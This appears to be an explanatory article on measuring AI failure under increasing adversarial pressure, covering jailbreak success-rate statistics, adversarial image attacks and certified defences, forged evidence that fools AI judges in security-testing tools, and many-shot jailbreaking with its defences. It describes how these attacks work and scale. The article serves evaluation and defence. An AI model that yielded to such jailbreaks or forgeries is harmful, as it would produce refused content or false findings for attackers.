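# How AI model failure changes as adversarial pressure increases

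## Attack pressure, failure rates and the shapes a curve can take

Adversarial pressure is any quantity that an attacker can increase to make an AI model more likely to fail. An attacker can put more examples into a prompt, make more attempts, argue for more rounds, use more computing power, or change the input more. Researchers raise one of these quantities in steps, count the failures at each step and plot the result. The shape of the curve matters to anyone who runs a model because they have time to react if failures rise slowly, but not if they jump suddenly.

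Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers first train a model on a lot of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it further to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its safety training should have made it refuse. The model's context is all the input it receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation.

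The software that runs a model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. A single test is therefore weak evidence, and researchers measure rates instead. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack works.

An everyday example is a child who keeps asking for sweets before dinner when a parent has decided against it. The number of requests is the pressure, and a yes is a failure. Across a hundred such families, the failure rate at the tenth request can be measured in two ways. The cumulative rate is the share of parents who have said yes at least once by then, and the current rate is the share who say yes to the tenth request itself. If parents become firmer as the evening goes on, the current rate falls, but the cumulative rate can't, because it still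 counts the parents who gave in earlier.

### Cumulative and current rates

If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises with $N$ even though the model is equally safe on every attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 1% and gets 98% after 392 attempts.

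The cumulative rate rises even for a model that gets harder to break with each attempt. Suppose the hazard (the chance of failing at this step, given no failure so far) starts at 10% and halves with every attempt. The cumulative rate is then 10% after one attempt, 14.5% after two and 16.6% after three, and it levels off near 19%. When success means at least one success so far, the rate cannot fall as attempts are added, so "success increases with the number of attempts" is not a finding about the model. Any finding would be in how fast the curve climbs and whether it levels off.

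Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment. They sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. A second model, acting as judge, found no successes in one response per request. With 100 responses per request from the same Llama model, it found at least one success for half of the requests. This suggests that many of the requests had a small chance of success on each try, too small to show up in a single response. The 50% figure also depends on the judge. The researchers' own informal reading gave 42%, while a check that looked only for stock refusal phrases gave 100%, though some of those "successes" were incoherent.

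One of the two rates can also change while the other stays nearly flat. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per prompt from Llama 2 models under each of 49 settings that varied how randomly the models chose tokens. The one-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 climbed as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small increase like that makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

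Failure rates don't automatically rise with context length if a researcher tests a fresh batch of cases at each length, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and calculates a separate rate for each. The rate could even fall, because long text might bury the harmful request or confuse the model so much that it produces nothing useful. If the rate still rises at each longer length, the increase reflects the model's behavior rather than the way failures are counted.

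### Five shapes, and what it takes to show them

In a **steady rise**, each equal step in pressure adds about the same amount to the failure rate. Showing one requires current rates at several evenly spaced levels, with enough cases at each. With 100 cases and a true rate of 20%, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by eight points either way, which makes small steps hard to detect. A steady rise must eventually end because rates can't exceed 100%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) deals with a similar limit in how far a prompt can shift the values that a model expresses. Its formula has a linear term for low pressure and a quadratic correction for high pressure, where the shift slows or reverses. A quadratic that bends downwards must eventually fall, so a reversal predicted by this kind of formula is weak evidence of a real one until someone has measured points beyond the peak.

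A **power law** has the form $y = ax^b$, where $x$ is the attack pressure and $y$ is the outcome. Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log a + b\log x$, which is a straight line on log-log axes with slope $b$ and intercept $\log a$. If $b$ is 0.5, quadrupling the pressure doubles the outcome, whether the attacker goes from 1 example to 4 or from 100 to 400. The levels tested should therefore grow by multiples (such as 1, 4, 16, 64) and span at least a factor of a hundred, because almost any curve looks straight over a short range. The shape matters most for many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with example exchanges for the model to imitate.

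At a **threshold**, failure goes from rare to common within a narrow range of pressure. A sigmoid is a more gradual, S-shaped version that is flat, then steep, then flat again. Researchers often summarise it by the half-effect dose, a term from pharmacology for the dose at which the effect reaches 50%. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of foreign text, and checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of texts from a matching run with no inserted text. This measures drift, which need not be harmful. With about 40 tokens, half the runs ended in a different cluster, but two runs with no inserted text also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, by chance. The curve flattened near 67%, so the inserted text never added more than about 32 percentage points. To support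 a claim of a threshold, a study needs that zero-pressure control, closely spaced pressure levels on the steep part of the curve, and some levels well beyond it to find the plateau.

A **rise followed by a fall** is easy to produce by accident. In a version of the experiment where the model kept its full history, Kaplanski measured the share of runs that the injected text moved into a new cluster and that were still there at the end. The share was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Repeating one piece of text instead of combining different ones gave nearly the same dip, so the variety of the text was not the cause. Roughly half of the dip came from labelling the new cluster at the moment of injection, when the injected text still dominated the sample. Letting the runs continue for another 50 steps shrank the dip by 73%, to a size that chance could explain. To show a fall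 convincingly, a study needs current rates on both sides of the peak and a check that its measure captures the same thing at high pressure as at low.

If pressure is a budget, so that the attacker may change the input by *up to* some amount, a larger budget includes every smaller change, and the best possible attack cannot do worse with it. If measured success drops as the budget grows, the attack is therefore probably faulty, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper also recommends testing larger budgets until the attack succeeds every time. Neither rule applies to a current rate at one exact dose, which can fall as the dose increases.

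**Hysteresis** means that the failure rate depends on past pressure as well as current pressure, so it stays above its starting level after the pressure is removed. Detecting it requires two curves, one measured as pressure rises and one as it falls back through the same levels. Most studies measure only the rising curve.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) describes a workable minimum test for hysteresis. The model answers a factual multiple-choice question in a clean context. In a paired conversation, the user pushes one fixed wrong answer, first mildly and then insistently, before withdrawing the claim or asking the model to ignore it. The model then answers the question again. The hysteresis gap is the probability the model now assigns to that wrong answer minus the probability it assigned in the clean context. The subtraction accounts for wrong answers that are likely even without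 pressure. Control conversations help separate the effect of pressure and withdrawal from the effect of a longer conversation. A full sweep would also take measurements at each level as the pressure is reduced.

If a model has fixed weights and no stored notes, opening a new conversation at every pressure level leaves it with no history to depend on. A sweep run this way will find no hysteresis, however badly the model recovers within a single conversation. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on agents with a simulated mood, measures hysteresis as the area between the mood's descent and its recovery. The version without memory scored zero, simple persistence gave 4.36 and the strongest inertia gave 21.19. The agents were designed to have that inertia, so the figures illustrate the measure but are not evidence about ordinary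 chatbots.

### What the axes do to a curve

The same data can look like a gentle slope or a cliff. As an invented example, suppose the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer equals 10 divided by the square root of the number of examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Negative log of the chance | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
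| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 73% |

On log-log axes the middle column is a straight line, with no sudden change. The last column forms an S when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. On ordinary axes, the chance rises steeply to 29% within the first sixteenth of the width, then climbs slowly. A tester with 100 cases per level would almost certainly see no failures at one example and would have about an even chance of seeing none at four, and might then report that the danger "appears" at 16.

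The mathematics in the example comes from a dispute about emergent abilities, which are skills that models seem to gain suddenly as they get bigger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right a little more often as it grows, but scores only when a whole string of tokens is right, the small gains multiply into a jump. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. A pass mark has the same effect. In a simple case from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the underlying score grows with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only pass or fail, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. Jailbreak judges also usually record only pass or fail.

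Some jumps remain even with better scoring, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks with two graded measures and still found a tipping point. Averaging across models can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into a good cluster and a bad one, so whether the plot looked smooth or abrupt depended on which copies were included. These results concern training, but the same precautions apply to attacks. A claimed threshold is credible once it appears on a graded score and in individual models, and the plot's axes are clearly shown.

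### Why a success rate needs its pressure

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, and Best-of-N, which tries random variations. Which attack was stronger depended on the number of attempts. TAP had the higher success rate at five attempts, 60.5% to 43.5%, but Best-of-N led at 100 attempts, 96.0% to 91.5%.

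Some published comparisons allow one attack method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one that compared an attack success rate of 89%, based on the best of 392 responses, with a rate of 31% based on a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The numbers companies publish need the same care. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, such an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. A later VentureBeat comparison noted that Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.8 gave rates for several different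 numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

The same amount of pressure can produce different failure rates depending on how it is worded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models on factual questions, replacing the standard pressure script with twelve others. The measured rate of collapse fell by 13 to 29 points on average, depending on the model. To be usable, a failure rate therefore needs to be reported with the kind, amount and wording of the pressure, and with whether the rate is cumulative or current.

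Developers who train a model, and operators who build products on it, have to decide at what attack pressure to intervene and when it is safe to stop.

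## The size of a change to the input

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it choose the wrong class by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The adversarial pressure here is the size of the alteration.

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm. The most common norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, treating each as a list of numbers. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all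 the changes, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values changed.

The attacker's budget, the largest change allowed to the input, has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, but an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace it with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer.

### Why the true curve cannot fall

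A robustness-perturbation curve plots the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right, whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Turned upside down, it is a failure curve, and Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined it that way:

$$R(\varepsilon) = P(\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \neq y)$$

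Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is its correct class and $f(x')$ is the class that the classifier gives to the altered picture. An input counts as a failure if any change within the budget makes the classifier wrong. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the curve never falls as the budget grows. It is a cumulative rate over the size of the change instead of the number of attempts, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

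*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports failure rates for small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows three of the paper's five networks. One was trained normally, one was trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training, which takes extra computing power), and one was trained with a "robust loss", which penalises an estimate of the worst error on pictures close to the original.

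| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training looks best at the smallest budget, but the robust loss does much better at the other two. A researcher who tested only one budget could have concluded that either method was best, depending on the budget. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three recent conferences and found that 12 reported a single budget.

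### When a measured curve falls or levels off

Testers cannot try every possible change to a picture, so the failure rate they measure at each size of change depends on the attack they use. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but an attack can fail even when one exists, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which lists how much the classifier's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. The attack adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by adding random noise, but changes that fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust because the attack fails to find those changes, although a better search would find them.

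A failure rate that falls as the budget grows is a clear sign of a faulty attack, and one that levels off short of total failure is also suspicious. Carlini and colleagues point out that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of half the full colour range lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same answer, which is right for only 10% of them if there are ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy at that budget is 40%, the attack isn't working properly.

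Their 2019 checklist also compares attacks with one another. A many-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack with access to the gradients should beat one that uses only the model's answers. Random noise shouldn't find errors that a directed search missed, and doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate. They warn that a useless defence could still pass every check.

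Results for one defence, DiffPure, show how much the attack matters. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming picture, then cleans it up with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. It does this to try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. The original paper reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Later evaluations measured 46.84% and 45.83%, and one that controlled the randomness measured 16.8%.

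*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured the effect of the randomness. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% when the defence drew new noise for the test, and 23.7% when it reused the noise the attacker had prepared the change against. Averaging the gradient over many noise draws, the standard way to attack a randomised defence, lowered the first figure only to 59.3%. Liu and Wei attribute the gap to gradient masking. That may be slightly unfair to the defence, since a real attacker can't know the next noise draw, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep fresh randomness secret. But this protection can shrink whenever someone finds a better way to attack the average, whereas the 23.7% doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret.

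Standard benchmarks still compare defences at a single fixed budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the failure rate across the whole range of budgets instead. They run several attacks on each picture, each searching for the smallest change that causes an error, and keep the smallest one found. The failure rate at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of pictures for which that change is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, where they reran attacks built for a fixed budget in a binary search for the smallest budget that worked.

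Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defences under four norms. When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences with the standard fixed-budget set of attacks, 17 moved at least five places as the $\ell_2$ budget changed. The defence that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$, the norm it was trained for, ranked in the bottom half under the other three norms.

A curve built from the smallest known changes can never fall, because it counts the pictures whose smallest known change is within the allowed size. A dip in the curve therefore can't reveal a weak attack, as it once could. A weak attack instead produces a smooth curve that lies too far to the right, which researchers can detect by searching harder and seeing whether the curve moves. Scionis and colleagues do this with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the model. On defences that they had not used to design the method, the largest budget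 scored about 99 out of 100 on an index where 100 matches the best result from their whole pool of attacks. All of those attacks use gradients, though, so the method can still overrate a defence that masks its gradients.

### How individual thresholds make an S

Each input has its own smallest change that fools the classifier, and the size of that change is written $\tau$ (tau). No allowed change fools the classifier while the size limit is below $\tau$, and at least one does once the limit reaches $\tau$. For a single input and a classifier without randomness, the failure curve is therefore a vertical step from 0 to 1 at $\tau$.

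The curve for a whole set of inputs adds up these steps. At budget $\varepsilon$, the failure rate is the share of inputs with $\tau \le \varepsilon$, which is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If most thresholds cluster around a middle value and a few lie well to either side, the curve is a sigmoid. It rises slowly as the budget passes the few lowest thresholds, quickly around the middle value, and slowly again through the few highest.

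Suppose a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong before any attack, so their thresholds are zero. The other 95% have thresholds that follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the failure rate is:

$$R(\varepsilon) = 0.05 + 0.95\,\Phi(\varepsilon - 4)$$

| Largest change allowed | Failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 7% |
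| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 6 | 98% |

Increasing the size of the change from 0 to 2 adds about two percentage points to the failure rate, while increasing it from 3 to 4 adds 32. Someone who tested only up to size 2 might conclude that the model hardly responds to pressure.

The 20% at size 3 is the share of inputs that fail against a perfect attacker, not the chance that any given input fails. The rest are safe at that size. Repeating the attack on a safe input won't help the attacker, whereas it can help against a chatbot that chooses its words at random.

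The curve is steeper when the thresholds are closer together. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, failure would climb from 7% to 98% between sizes 3.8 and 4.2. Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every point lies at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the classifier's decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, so the failure rate jumps from zero to one at a single size. For the same points and classifier, the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ distances differ from point to point, and the failure rate rises in several steps. A threshold in the population curve can therefore come from the choice of norm as well as from the model.

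Training can also bunch the thresholds together. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some defended models changed slope at roughly the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary to just beyond that budget for many inputs. Such a model would do well in the standard test but much worse against an attacker who used a slightly larger budget.

Liu and Wei checked the derivation on real data. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they ran a binary search for the smallest change that fooled the classifier. These thresholds formed a bell curve plus a spike at zero from the pictures that the classifier got wrong without any attack. This distribution has the same form as the one in the worked example, and it produced the expected S. They found the same form on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

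They then used the distribution of thresholds to predict how well a defence would work. The defence is a diffusion model that, with its randomness fixed, shrinks the attacker's change before it reaches the classifier. If it shrinks every change to a quarter of its size, the attacker needs a change four times as large, and the failure curve stretches to the right without changing its basic shape. For three versions of the defence, the predicted accuracies under attack were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured accuracies were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The prediction was somewhat too optimistic for the second version, probably in part because the curve is so steep there that a small error in the shrinkage makes a large difference.

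### What a certificate guarantees

An attack can show that a change of a given size alters a classifier's answer, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no change of that size would. A certified defence proves that no change within a given distance of the input, called the certified radius, can alter the answer. *RRISE* (2026) stresses that this guarantee holds however the change was produced, so a better attack method can't invalidate it.

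The best-known method is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class would receive a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

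$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 60% vote certifies a radius of 0.13, a 90% vote 0.64 and a 99% vote 1.16. The reason is that a small shift to the input changes the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. The proof treats the classifier as a black box, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method therefore works with any classifier.

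The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. It applies to one input at a time and to one norm. The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Good estimates take a lot of computation. *RRISE* cites up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

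Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are classified correctly and certified, falls as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, which certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5, 50.3% at 1.5 and 29.2% at 3. Some of the other 70.8% may also be safe at radius 3, but the method couldn't prove it.

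Attacks and certificates together give a range for the true failure rate. If attacks of a given size break 30% of inputs and certificates cover 50%, the true rate lies between 30% and 50%. The range can be wide. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by as much as 30 percentage points. Part of that gap exists because the two figures used different norms and the measured one excluded inputs that the detector already misclassified.

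### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

Researchers can change a language model's internal activations by a measured amount, but an outside attacker can usually change only the text the model reads, which, unlike an image, has no pixel values to adjust slightly. One natural measure of the size of a change to text is the share of the text that the attacker writes.

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) applies this measure to tools that look for security holes. Such a tool sends a test attack to a website or other system, reads the response and decides whether the attack worked. Someone hostile who controls part of the response can fake the signs of a successful attack and make the tool report a hole that doesn't exist. Fujiyama and Shamim compared a fixed rule, which looks for particular signs in the response, with eight AI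 judges that read the same response.

They began with 147 cases in which the rule and all the judges correctly reported no hole. For each case, they tried a list of forgeries at 13 budgets, where the budget $\alpha$ was the share of the response that the attacker could write. A case counted as a failure if any forgery within the budget produced a false confirmation. As with images, the failure rate therefore cannot fall as the budget grows. In a related control, deleting text without adding any caused no false confirmations in 161 cases, which suggests that the forgeries caused the failures, not the loss of real evidence.

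Their breakpoint is the smallest budget at which the failure rate has made half of its total rise:

$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : F(\alpha) \ge F_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_{\max} - F_{\min})\}$$

In the worked example above, failure rises from 5% to 100%, so the halfway point is 52.5% and the breakpoint is size 4. Fujiyama and Shamim call a curve flat if its total rise is below a threshold for noise, which is always at least five percentage points. Any other curve is a cliff if it goes from 10% to 90% of its rise within a quarter of the tested range, and gradual if it takes more.

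| Decider | Shape | Total rise (percentage points) | Breakpoint (share of response) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rule | Cliff | 100 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cliff | 84 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | Gradual | 68 | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | Cliff | 54 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradual | 45 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Cliff | 22 | 60% |
| Three coding models | Flat | Under 3 | None |

For a response of median length, 2% is about six characters and 50% is about 157. Fooling the rule therefore took a much smaller change than fooling the typical judge, even though the tool labels the rule's findings "confirmed" and treats the judges' findings as opinions.

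The breakpoint is easy to misread without the total rise. Qwen2.5 has the highest breakpoint in the table, at 60%, but half of its rise is only 11 points, so the attacker fooled it in roughly one case in nine at that level. Llama 3.1 was already wrong in at least 42% of cases at its breakpoint of 50%.

The rates behind the flat curves are lower bounds because the forgeries in this test came from a fixed list, just as rates measured with a weak attack on an image classifier are lower bounds. Fujiyama and Shamim also searched for the shortest successful forgery in each case against four judges, including DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, one of the three models with flat curves. That model had shown a rise of less than one point in the main test, but the search fooled it in 8 of 12 cases, with a median forgery length of 79 characters. Twelve cases is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the model's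 flat curve reflected the list of forgeries at least as much as the model itself.

The same search narrows the gap between rules and judges but does not close it. Three characters were enough to defeat the tool's own rule in every case where the search succeeded, while defeating the four judges took medians of 20 to 79 characters. The eight judges in the main test were small, openly available models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. One application supplied 84% of the evidence, and Shamim works for the company that makes the tool.

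Adding a judge to the rule did not help when either could confirm a finding, and attacks fooled the combination in 99% of cases. It did help to base the decision on evidence that the attacker couldn't write, such as a secret value chosen for each test or a signal sent through a separate channel. Where no such evidence existed, the revised tool required two independent signs. This cut successful forgeries from 97% to 0%, but the tool confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings that the original rules had confirmed on unaltered evidence.

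Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the rest by letting the tool refer doubtful findings to a person. The tool then missed none of the 39 and still confirmed no forgeries, but it referred 97% of the attacked cases, so an attacker could still waste the reviewers' time. The protection also assumes that the attacker is a third party. If the tested system is hostile, it receives the secret values during the test and can send back whatever the tool checks for.

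## The number of harmful examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context.

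Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. Adding more exchanges increases the adversarial pressure. Short context windows kept this number low until 2023, when the longest grew from about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) to as many as 10 million (several novels).

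### From 5 examples to 256

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how the attack's effectiveness grows with the number of examples. They tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Their prompts included requests for help with harmful acts such as deception, yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions to see whether the model would reply with an insult, as the assistant in the examples did.

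On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The failure rate on harmful requests was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models. Each rate counts only the failures at that number of examples, so the method did not force the rates to rise as examples were added.

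Counting harmful answers shows little while a model still refuses nearly everything, so Anil and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the model assigned to answers. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model would produce exactly that answer. The negative logarithm of this chance falls as the answer becomes more likely, even if the chance only rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

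On every task they tried, this measure followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the negative log-probability, averaged over many questions and sets of examples, and $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the level it approaches as $n$ grows. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$. If $K$ is positive, the curve flattens as $n$ grows. If $K$ is 3, the typical probability of the harmful answer stays below about 5% ($e^{-3}$) however many examples the attacker adds.

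The left side converts fairly directly into a failure rate for a yes-or-no question, but not for a long answer, where it refers to one exact wording. The probability of any one wording is tiny even when a harmful answer of some kind is almost certain. For long answers, the law therefore describes how fast the attack gains strength, but not how often it succeeds.

The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore looks like ordinary in-context learning with harmful material. This makes it hard to defend against, because a change that stops a model from learning from harmful examples may also stop it from learning from useful ones. Larger models are generally better at in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they also had larger exponents, so they needed fewer harmful examples to reach a given probability of failure.

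### Newer models

Later tests mostly find lower rates on large commercial models, but the rates still rise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, raised the number of examples from 32 to 256. The success rate rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. At 256 examples, it was 10.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Only on Llama 3.1 8B did the rate not rise steadily, peaking at 63.5% with 64 examples. The exact numbers of examples are uncertain, though, because the paper's main results list the same 63.5% and 39.5% as rates at 32 examples.

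Two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seem to conflict. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that plain harmful questions and answers had a 0% success rate on it. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* that the success rate rose clearly within a dozen examples on both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives their success rates for text prompts.

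| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 29% | 38% |
| 8 | 36% | 40% |
| 12 | 47% | 51% |

This is probably because Zhang and colleagues had also altered the final question, using a separate attack. That attack alone succeeded 11% of the time on GPT-5.4, and adding the examples raised the success rate. Anil and colleagues had found that combining their examples with another jailbreak could reduce the number of examples needed. A model can therefore resist plain examples completely in a test and still respond to them once something else has weakened its refusals.

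### Defences that delay failure

The power law gives a way to judge a defence. Suppose the attack becomes reliable once the negative log-probability has fallen to some level $L$. With $K = 0$, setting $Cn^{-\alpha} = L$ gives the number of examples the attacker needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and by 16 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. A defence that raises $C$ can therefore greatly increase that number, but some finite number of examples will always be enough. Only a defence that brings $\alpha$ close to zero, or raises $K$, prevents the attack at every prompt length.

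Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the exponent while they trained models. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Both methods raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither method reduced the exponent. Training on the attack itself, with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer, had the same result. $K$ didn't change noticeably either.

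A defense that only delays the attack may be enough if a company's model has a short context. An attack that takes 1,000 examples can't work on a model with room for 200. But this protection weakens when the company lengthens the context or an attacker combines the examples with another jailbreak.

Defences that change the prompt but not the model varied widely in effectiveness. In the 2024 tests, prompts with 205 harmful examples produced deceptive content 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt cut this only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the attacker's text cut it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

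The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. Chen and colleagues inserted a single refusal example into prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, on which the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense. The success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question. With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at about 4% or below on all four models, from 32 harmful examples to 256. The model refused harmless questions about as often as before (9.2%, compared with 9.0%, on one of two standard tests).

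Harmless examples can work in a similar way, but they can also weaken a model's general performance. Zhang and colleagues placed five of them just before the final question in every text prompt to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that also reads images, and the attack success rate fell from 53% to 36%. But adding eight such examples to ordinary prompts lowered a larger Qwen model's average score on general ability tests from 79.1 to 76.8. They got a better result, an attack success rate of 24%, by adding the examples only when a separate detector was unsure about a prompt and refusing outright when the detector was confident the prompt was harmful.

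### Can training change the exponent?

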